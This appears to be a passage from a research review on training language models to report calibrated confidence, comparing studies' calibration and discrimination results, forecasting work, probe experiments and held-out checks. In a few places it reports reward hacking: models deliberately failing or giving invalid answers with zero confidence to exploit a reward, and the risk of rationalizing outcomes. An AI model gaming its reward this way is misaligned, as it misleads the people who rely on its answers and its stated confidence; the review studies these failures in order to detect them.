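The out-of-domain average covers very different results. These are the six sets for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA, in order of accuracy:

| Question set | Accuracy, combined reward | ECE, combined reward | ECE, correctness-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
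| MATH500 | 45% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Calibration was best on TriviaQA, where accuracy was close to the model's 62% on HotpotQA. It was worst on SimpleQA, where accuracy was lowest and the model was mostly overconfident, and on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was highest and the model was mostly underconfident. Only 12% of the SimpleQA answers were right, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of the ECE, and the rest must be overconfidence. Only 9% of the CommonsenseQA answers were wrong, so at least 0.21 of the ECE there must be underconfidence. If nearly all the error on each dataset was in the main direction, average confidence was about 0.46 on SimpleQA and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, a difference of 15 points, while accuracy differed by 79 points.

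On CommonsenseQA, the model trained only for correctness had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the model trained with a scoring-rule reward. The correctness-only model stated 85% to 100% confidence on nearly every question, and it happened to answer 91% of them correctly. Its AUROC was 0.50, which means its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues rightly treat the lower ECE as a coincidence.

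### Mathematics and the cost of a warm-up

Training on mathematics gave weaker results. The combined reward lowered ECE to 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere, but AUROC was only 0.67 and 0.60 respectively, so here discrimination was also worse on unfamiliar questions. The model's written analyses were generic and rarely referred to specific steps of the solution.

Damani and colleagues added supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write critiques of 500 solutions, without confidence values, and trained their model to imitate the critiques. Expected calibration error then fell to 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on unfamiliar datasets, and AUROC rose to 0.78 and 0.66, respectively. But accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets dropped to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning and 47.8% before any training.

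Most of this loss came from a formatting error. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, even when the question had nothing to do with mathematics. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, but it also raised ECE to 0.21 and lowered AUROC to 0.62. Some of the warm-up's apparent benefit may therefore have come from misplaced numbers that the model could easily classify as wrong.

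### The written analysis and other rewards

The combined-reward model differs from the correctness-only model in the reward it was trained on and in the analysis it writes before stating a confidence. Damani and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by changing the instructions at test time.

| HotpotQA-trained model | Tokens per reply, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets |
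|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward, with analysis | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Combined reward, without analysis | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness-only reward, with analysis | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness-only reward, without analysis | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The reward affects calibration far more than the analysis does. A developer could drop the analysis, which makes up more than half of the text, and keep most of the calibration. However, the model in the second row wrote analyses throughout its training, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do if it had never written any.

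The analysis probably makes information already in the solution easier to use. When Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to judge answers, those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better when given the analysis. A classifier with 7 billion parameters did about as well without it, presumably because it could find the weak points from the solution alone.

On HotpotQA, replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one lowered accuracy slightly, from 62.1% to 59.5%, and gave an ECE of 0.07 in-domain and 0.21 out-of-domain. The model didn't start giving up on questions, although under this reward giving up can score higher than trying. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining, which amounts to the exam-style rule with a single threshold, left ECE at 0.31.

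Contrary to Tan and colleagues' account, two other experiments ended in deliberate failure. In one, accuracy fell to zero when the Brier score was the only reward. The other used an invented task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic version of the combined reward, the model learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. With the Brier version, it kept guessing, was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

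### Training only the confidence

A model can't fail on purpose if it can't change the answer it rates. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) therefore have the model answer first, then treat the answer as fixed input and train only the confidence tokens. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the reward is a clipped logarithmic score. They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA with PPO.

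On new TriviaQA questions, ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A trained probe reached about the same ECE but a lower AUROC, 0.82. Results on unfamiliar questions were mixed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE did not improve, going from 0.28 to 0.29. This method too improved discrimination more reliably than calibration.

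Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach. They took the model they had already trained on correctness alone and trained only its analysis and confidence with the Brier score. The result had an ECE of 0.08 but an AUROC of just 0.53. They suspect the earlier training had reduced the variety of the model's replies, which would leave few different confidence values for reinforcement learning to select from.

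Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid reinforcement learning altogether. At the point where the model is about to write its confidence, they read off the probability qᵢ that it gives to each whole number i from 0 to 100 and compute

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ × (z − i/100)².

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it stated its confidence many times. It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence value closest to its true chance of being right. Because the formula covers every value, the model gets feedback even on values it never writes. But the push toward a value is still proportional to qᵢ, so the model is slow to learn to use values it gives little probability.

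Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA. Llama 3.1 8B improved from an ECE of 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA, and Ministral 8B from 0.68 to 0.10. Qwen2.5-7B only went from 0.63 to 0.42, so a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration even on familiar questions. On four other sets, average ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.13 for Llama, from 0.31 to 0.25 for Qwen and from 0.38 to 0.21 for Ministral. (The averages published in the paper are different because they include HotpotQA.)

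### Targets based on the spread of answers

A single right or wrong verdict is a noisy signal, since it doesn't reveal whether the answer had a 0.6 or a 0.9 chance of being right. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replace it with an estimate in three steps:

- They sample several answers to each question, convert them to vectors that represent their meaning, and compute an entropy that is high when the answers differ widely.
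- They turn this entropy s into a probability of error with the curve σ(As + B), a method called Platt scaling. They choose A and B to fit answers marked right or wrong.
- They reward the model for stating an uncertainty u close to this target t, with reward 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|).

Scoring by absolute difference does less harm here than when a model is scored against single outcomes. The target depends only on the question, so a model that can predict the target scores highest by stating it, to within the tolerance of 0.05. The answers are fixed beforehand, as in *Rewarding Doubt*.

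In one study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in-domain and from 0.32 to 0.03 on GSM8K. A model trained with the Brier score alone had an ECE of 0.16 in-domain and 0.33 on GSM8K, where it was no better than the untrained model. Both trained models had an AUROC of 0.67 on GSM8K, so their confidence separated correct from incorrect answers equally well and differed only in its level.

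This comparison may be unfair to the Brier score. All replies in a group rate the same fixed answer, so they share one outcome. In that situation, GRPO's division by the standard deviation favors extreme confidence. Jenane and colleagues describe their rewards as normalized within each group, which suggests that they kept the division. It wouldn't harm training on their entropy target, because the best reply in a group is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. GSM8K is also their only unfamiliar dataset, and the results of Damani and colleagues ranged from 0.06 to 0.34 across datasets.

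### Additions to the combined reward

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model report a confidence c in its answer and a confidence r in its reasoning. It subtracts a × (c − r)² from the combined reward if the answer is correct and b × r² if it is wrong, where a and b are weights. The aim is to allow high confidence in an answer only when confidence in the reasoning is also high.

With both penalties, the reward is no longer proper. If both weights are 1 and the answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, the best values to state are c = 0.4 and r = 0.2. The reward therefore favors underconfidence, which might look like better calibration on hard, unfamiliar questions. This can't fully explain the results, because the version with only the penalty for wrong answers had the lowest out-of-domain ECE (0.15), and its best c is the true probability. The full method had an ECE of 0.16 and the plain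 combined reward 0.20. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.55 in every version, so the additions mostly changed the level of confidence.

Lee and Lee also independently repeated the experiments of Damani and colleagues, with the same model but different test sets. Training on HotpotQA with the combined reward gave an ECE of 0.07 in-domain and 0.20 out-of-domain, close to the original results. AUROC again held steady on unfamiliar questions, but it was only 0.57 both in-domain and out-of-domain, compared with 0.69 and 0.68 in the original.

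In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a correct answer with 2c − c² and a wrong one with −c², which is the combined reward in another notation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on five sets of factual questions. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and the share of errors with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%. When the trained model searched for evidence only when its confidence was low, it got 42% of answers exactly right, compared with 28% for the untrained model searching on every question.

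The ECE of 0.05 understates the model's miscalibration, however, because overconfidence on some question sets and underconfidence on others partly cancel when their answers go into the same bins. Measured separately on each set, ECE ranged from 0.03 to 0.21. The trained model was underconfident on TriviaQA, where it was right 68% of the time with an average confidence of about 0.48. It was overconfident on 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts, where it was right 28% of the time with an average confidence of about 0.44. The same training on Qwen2.5-7B gave an ECE of 0.04, but that model used only eight confidence values, most of them low, and was right only 21% of the time.

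### The results side by side

The table shows ECE before and after training. For *ConfTuner* and *Rewarding Doubt*, the out-of-domain figures are plain averages over the unfamiliar sets.

| Study and reward | Model | Training questions | ECE, in-domain | ECE, out-of-domain | AUROC after training, in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, combined | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |
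| Damani and colleagues, combined | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
| Lee and Lee, combined | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.54 → 0.07 | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| Lee and Lee, combined | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.54 → 0.22 | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee, two confidences | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.49 → 0.16 | 0.59 / 0.57 |
| Lee and Lee, two confidences | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.49 → 0.16 | 0.60 / 0.54 |
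| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, logarithmic | Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.37 → 0.20 | 0.86 / 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues, supervised Brier | Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | – |
| Li and colleagues, supervised Brier | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | – |
| Li and colleagues, supervised Brier | Ministral 8B | HotpotQA | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | – |
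| Jenane and colleagues, Brier only | Qwen2.5-7B | Trivia and search queries | 0.42 → 0.16 | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.83 / 0.67 |
| Jenane and colleagues, entropy target | Qwen2.5-7B | Trivia and search queries | 0.42 → 0.07 | 0.32 → 0.03 | 0.82 / 0.67 |
| Guo and colleagues, combined | Llama, 8B | Factual questions | 0.38 → 0.05 | – | – |

Training lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) on unfamiliar questions in all but one case. In studies that tested more than one unfamiliar set, the average after training was between 0.13 and 0.25, even though ECE on familiar questions ranged from 0.02 to 0.42. Good calibration on familiar questions is therefore a poor guide to calibration on unfamiliar ones.

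Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons between studies. Lee and Lee trained the same model as Damani and colleagues, on the same collection of mathematics problems and with the same reward, yet their in-domain ECE is 0.22, compared with 0.10 for Damani and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the tests Lee and Lee count as in-domain include problems from the AMC and AIME competitions, which are much harder than most of the training problems.

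The studies also grade answers differently. Damani and colleagues require an exact match on HotpotQA but use a language model as judge for trivia. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accept a TriviaQA answer if its words overlap enough with the reference, and Jenane and colleagues grade with GPT-4o-mini. A stricter grader lowers measured accuracy, so the same stated confidence looks more excessive. Some models had already been instruction-tuned before this training, and others hadn't. All of them have at most about 8 billion parameters, and none is close to the leading models of late 2026.

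### Forecasting events that haven't happened yet

Forecasting real events is a stricter test, because the model can't have memorized answers that didn't exist when its training data was collected. It also can't improve its score by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of 10,000 forecasting questions and tested it on other questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. They compared several training algorithms, including a modified GRPO. Damani and colleagues adopted this study's idea of dropping the division by the standard deviation.

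The best of these models had an ECE of 0.067 and a Brier score of 0.199, compared with 0.043 and 0.151 for the market's prices. A calibration error of 0.067, if spread evenly, adds only about 0.067² = 0.004 to the Brier score, so most of the gap in Brier scores must come from the model being worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. An average of seven models trained on 100,000 questions predicted significantly better than OpenAI's much larger o1, but not as well as the market.

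Later projects let the model search for evidence before it forecasts. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on questions that are still open and uses the negative Brier score as the reward once the outcome is known. It reports that forecasts improved over consecutive days of training. It uses GRPO, whose division by the standard deviation would be a risk here too because all forecasts in a group share one outcome.

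*Do Your Own Research* (2026) also uses the Brier score and takes more precautions against leaks. Every question closes after the underlying model's release, and all 265 test questions were resolved after the last training question. The model gets no market prices during training, so it can't earn its reward by copying them. The project also leaves out questions on which the market already put the probability of one outcome above 90%. Nearly certain events are easy to forecast well, so leaving them out makes the project's scores hard to compare with those of Turtel and colleagues.

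Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a reward based on a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize what happened. Whenever a likely event occurs, an exaggerated forecast scores better than an honest one, and training then reinforces the reasoning behind the exaggerated forecast. The Brier score favors honest forecasts only on average, so the model needs many similar questions before that average outweighs chance in individual outcomes.

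## What trained confidence tracks on unfamiliar questions

Models trained with scoring-rule rewards were often still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar subjects. This can happen even if nothing went wrong in training, because calibration depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model.

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to two kinds of question. It gets 90% of the easier kind and 70% of the harder kind right. If the two kinds are equally common, 80% of these answers are right and the model is calibrated. If the harder kind instead makes up 80% of the questions, accuracy at a confidence of 0.8 falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%. The model is now overconfident, although its accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed.

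### A changed mix and a changed relation

Statisticians call a change in the mix of questions covariate shift. In the example, the shift causes miscalibration only because the model gives both kinds of question the same confidence. If it gave 0.9 to the easier kind and 0.7 to the harder kind, it would be calibrated under any mix of the two. Better discrimination therefore also helps keep a model calibrated. A model that reports its average accuracy for every answer becomes miscalibrated whenever its overall accuracy changes.

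The relation between a question and correctness can also change, which is often called concept shift. A model that has learned who leads a country answers correctly until the country elects someone else, then gives the old answer with the same confidence. Giving each kind of question its own confidence wouldn't prevent this. If only the proportions of easy and hard questions change, a developer who knows the new proportions can calculate the new accuracy from old results, but a changed relation requires newly graded answers. A new subject can have the same effect as a changed relation if the model's confidence relies on a clue that is a weaker sign of correctness there.

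*CALIBER* (2026) cites a 2019 paper by Ovadia and others for the point that a model's confidence can be reliable on tasks like those it was trained on but not on tasks that differ from them. Its method trains a model on mathematics problems to give one confidence before its reasoning and another after it. For models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, this produced lower ECE on trivia questions and graduate-level science questions than the best method that uses a single confidence. The paper still describes calibration on unfamiliar questions as challenging.

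### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

How well a model's confidence carries over to unfamiliar questions depends on the clue it relies on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) set out to identify that clue in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They followed *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and others, 2022) in asking for confidence before the model answers and in reading it from a probe instead of from generated text.

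They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and an arithmetic set of their own. Two of the three came in versions with four and with ten options, which made five sets in all. For each question, they recorded the probability pᵢ that the original model gave to each option. The probability of the correct option is the model's accuracy on that question. With M options, output consistency is

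consistency = 1 + (Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log M,

which is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 either way, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

Yax and colleagues then trained a copy of each model, with a linear probe at its last layer, to predict the original model's accuracy on each question. They used squared error as the loss, which is a proper scoring rule. The copy can no longer answer questions, so this training couldn't teach it to fail them deliberately. No topic appeared in both the training and test data. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, the models trained on eleven subjects, including law and physics, and were tested on history, philosophy and computer science.

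On the test topics, the trained confidence had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models stated before training. The correlation improved for every model and every question set. Some of the gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of a written number, since the comparison changed both the training and the method of measurement.

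The correlation with accuracy hides a difference between subjects. These are the figures for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on test topics from the set it was trained on:

| Questions | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, four options | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Over all ten models, the correlation of trained confidence with accuracy was 0.12 lower than its correlation with consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

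On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was high where the model reliably chose the right option, but also on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong one. Its confidence never fell below 0.25, although its accuracy on many questions was far lower. A predictor based on consistency would have the same floor, because when consistency is 0, the model chooses each of the four options, including the correct one, with a probability of 0.25.

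Yax and colleagues suspected that the arithmetic result came from the similarity of the questions. The test questions there were multiplications by a one-digit number, while training included additions with one-digit numbers and multiplications with longer ones. To check, they tested every trained model on all five sets:

| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
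|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five sets | −0.13 |

Confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency only when a model trained on arithmetic was answering arithmetic questions. When models were trained on the other subjects, their confidence followed consistency more closely, even on arithmetic questions.

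They also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the training data. An embedding model turned each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they averaged each test question's distance to its 100 nearest training questions. As distance increased, confidence tended to be closer to consistency and further from accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Distance may not be the only cause. Difficulty in arithmetic depends on visible features, such as the number of digits, so a model can learn its success rate for each type of problem, but no such feature shows which facts about ophthalmology a model lacks.

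The order of learning fits the same account. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. With longer training on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but kept following consistency on the test topics. The models had evidently learned which training questions they get wrong, but this helped little with new questions.

Output consistency is encoded in the token probabilities, which the model computes from its last layer, so a probe placed there might detect consistency directly. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with the probe in the middle of the network. Confidence still followed consistency, but accuracy's advantage over consistency on arithmetic fell from 0.27 to 0.02. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.55.

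These findings cover only multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters according to the paper, though its list includes the somewhat larger Phi-4, and all of them ran in a compressed 4-bit form. None learned to state its confidence through reinforcement learning, so the claim that reward-trained models rely on the same clue is an inference. A model that writes out its reasoning first might also detect some errors that these models couldn't.

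### Is consistency a shortcut?

A model that bases its confidence only on the consistency of its answers can be perfectly calibrated on familiar questions. It minimizes squared error by reporting the average accuracy at each level of consistency. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions with near-total consistency and gets 850 right. The best confidence for all of them is 0.85, which is calibrated even though the 150 wrong answers get the same confidence as the correct ones. In a subject with more popular misconceptions, perhaps only 600 of 1,000 equally consistent answers are right. Confidence stays at 0.85, so the model is overconfident by 0.25. GPT-4 showed this pattern in 2023 tests by Tian and others, where the agreement among its answers was much worse calibrated on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, than on trivia.

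In experiments by Yax and colleagues, the link between trained confidence and accuracy does not transfer to unfamiliar questions, while the link to consistency is less precise but holds everywhere. This is almost the opposite of their initial worry, that training teaches shortcuts that fail under distribution shift. They argue that a model has access only to what it absorbed from its training text, not to the truth, and that it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Consistency would then be the best evidence it has. They compare consistency to first-person knowledge, and the accuracy learned on training topics to what an outside observer could learn from the model's record. They also cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, in which people's confidence in their perceptions followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

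One can also call consistency a shortcut, because the training target was accuracy and consistency only tends to accompany it. Whether this is the better description depends on whether the model had a more useful signal to learn. If the model's internal states differ between correct answers and the wrong answers it gives consistently, training missed a better signal.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for such a difference. They had Llama 3 8B complete factual sentences, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the prediction changed. They classed a wrong answer as an error of association if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. For example, a model might name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because texts often mention the two together.

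| | Errors of association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of detection methods | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refused after training to refuse such errors | 33% | 82% |

Errors of association made up only 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, which users probably ask about more often. Some of the overlap with correct answers follows from the classification, which selects errors that resemble correct answers in one respect. But Cheang and colleagues found the same resemblance in other internal measurements. This supports the view that many firm errors are hard to detect from the model's internal states, at least in a model of this size.

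There is some evidence of a more general signal. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes only on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets. Ordinary probes predict directly whether an answer is correct. The researchers instead added the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained their probes to predict from the model's activations whether that word fits. They added each word to half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so features of the answer alone can't reveal whether the word fits.

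| Model | Probe | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, HaluEval | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | With added word | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | With added word | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | With added word | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

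The probes with the added word did better in five of the six tests on unfamiliar sets. Bhandari and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary probes rely on cues specific to one dataset, such as the length of an answer. But their design doesn't fully exclude such cues, because their non-linear probes could learn that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones. The results also don't show whether the signal that transfers is anything other than consistency. And because they concern discrimination, they don't show how well calibrated the probes are on new questions.

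It is also doubtful how much of this is self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether one model would answer a question correctly from the internal states of another model that had read the same question. This worked as well as using the model's own states in mathematics, and for two of three models on factual questions. Part of the reason is that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. When only one model was right, predictions from a model's own states were about 5% better on factual questions and no better in mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also found that models have no systematic advantage in predicting their own correctness.

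Much of what predicts success is therefore how hard the question is in general. Yax and colleagues didn't test whether another model could have predicted the same consistency, so their comparison with first-person knowledge remains a conjecture.

### Transfer between ways of reporting confidence

Some researchers deliberately use consistency as a training target. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers to each question and recorded the share that matched the most common one. They replaced this share with the accuracy observed at that level of agreement, then fine-tuned the model to state that accuracy as its confidence. They used GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which are larger than most models in this field.

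Converting agreement to accuracy matters because agreement also depends on the sampling settings. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that agreement fell from 66% to 30% when the temperature was raised from 0.2 to 2.0, which makes sampling more random. Accuracy stayed near 37% for most of that range and ended at 33%. The same level of agreement can therefore correspond to different accuracy at different temperatures.

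On new questions from the three training sets, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17, with no significant change in accuracy. Results on unfamiliar subjects were weaker. After training on all three sets, ECE was 0.18 on medical questions and 0.20 on legal ones. On TruthfulQA, it rose from 0.10 to 0.18. One would expect a conversion learned on ordinary questions to mislead on TruthfulQA, because the true answer to each question contradicts a widespread false belief.

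Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether training transfers to another task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. If both tasks used the same internal estimate, training on one should help with the other. For each unfamiliar set, the table gives the chance that GPT-4.1-mini picks the question on which its sampled answers agree more, and the chance that it picks the question it gets right, in pairs where it gets only one right.

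| Training | TruthfulQA | Medical questions | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.70 |
| Stating confidence | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.74 |
| Comparing two questions | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.66 |
| Both tasks | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.73 |

Training models to state their confidence didn't reliably improve their comparisons, and the only significant gain was on medical questions. Training on comparisons improved neither the calibration nor the discrimination of stated confidence. The calibration result is expected, since the comparison task contains no numbers. Training on both tasks helped more widely. It lowered ECE to 0.15 on both medical and legal questions, and it improved comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini but not for Llama.

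Steyvers and colleagues write that the models were better at picking the question they answered more consistently than at picking the one they answered correctly, and take this as further evidence that confidence reflects consistency. Their results for GPT-4.1-mini are more mixed. After training on comparisons, it was much better at picking the more consistently answered question on TruthfulQA (0.68 against 0.56), but better at picking the correctly answered one on medical and legal questions.

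*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports more successful transfer in Llama 3.1 8B. In its Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer a question or hand it over. Fine-tuning on these decisions also improved the confidence the model stated in a separate task, although the training examples contained only the labels "answer" and "delegate". But the paper judges stated confidence by how well it matches the model's uncertainty among the answer options. This measures consistency rather than correctness, so the result shows that a model can learn to report its consistency in more than one form.

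The game has an advantage over simply asking a model how confident it is, because its design discourages the model from judging a question by superficial signs of difficulty (*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, 2025). After the researchers controlled for such signs, models' decisions in the game were in most cases more closely related to their uncertainty among the options than their self-reported confidence was. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, also report that a model's trained knowledge of what it knows carries over to settings it wasn't trained on.

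### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

Transfer may also fail because a model's stated confidence isn't connected to the internal signals that predict its accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the two in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, none of which had been trained on their own confidence. They fitted one linear probe to predict the model's success rate over 50 attempts at a question, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of the model's activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite.

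In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate, but the cosine similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's stated confidence is poor because it doesn't use the information it has about its chance of success.

A cosine near zero is weak evidence on its own. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, and two probes with nearly perpendicular weights can still give correlated outputs. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for each quantity and compared the two groups. The average angle between the groups was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with about 79 degrees for random groups.

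The relation between the directions for confidence and accuracy also depended on the prompt. For this test, the researchers used a different kind of direction, the difference between the average activations for high and low values. The similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for a confidence and a solution together. The researchers attribute this to interference from reasoning. But their joint prompt asks for the confidence first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so the written reasoning can hardly be the cause.

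To correct the model's stated confidence, Miao and Ungar shifted its activations along the confidence direction until the stated number matched the probe's accuracy estimate. On mathematics problems, this lowered ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. However, they had fitted the probe to problems from the same collection. A confidence direction found on mathematics also raised and lowered stated confidence on other subjects, but shifting confidence doesn't require knowing the right level for those subjects. They also didn't test whether their accuracy direction follows consistency, the way the trained probes of Yax and colleagues did on unfamiliar topics.

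Fine-tuning may supply the missing connection between a model's internal certainty and its reported confidence. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, the internal states behind a confidence report held more information about the model's uncertainty after training. Directions for reported confidence also aligned with directions for certainty about the answer, and shifting activations along these directions changed the reports while mostly preserving accuracy. Training again connects the report to the model's certainty among the options, which is just as high when the model is firmly wrong.

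## Held-out checks that could reveal a breakdown

Confidence training can improve one measure while another gets worse, so a developer needs several checks, all using questions held out of training. The table lists the main failures, the checks that reveal them and the measures that can still look fine.

| Failure | What reveals it | What can look fine | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence too high or too low overall | ECE, average confidence minus accuracy | AUROC | Graded answers |
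| Same confidence for right and wrong answers | AUROC, Brier score compared with a constant | ECE | Graded answers, with enough wrong ones |
| Confidence reward hacking | Accuracy by difficulty, abstention rate | ECE, Brier score and AUROC | A second model trained on correctness alone |
| Only a few confidence values in use | Spread of reported values | ECE on a single question set | Ungraded replies |
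| Poor calibration on new subjects | Splits by topic and by distance from the training data | Every in-domain measure | Graded questions on other subjects |
| Memorized test questions | Questions whose answers appeared after training | Any older benchmark | New questions, and time |
| High confidence in firmly held errors | AUROC among consistent answers | Overall averages | Repeated samples and grades |
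| Grader errors learned as truth | A second grader, preferably human | Anything the training grader scores | A few hundred regraded replies |

### What the checks involve

ECE is least informative when a model is usually right. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that uniformly high confidence can then give a deceptively low ECE. This happened with the model trained only for correctness on CommonsenseQA, where only AUROC showed that the model's confidence was useless for finding its errors.

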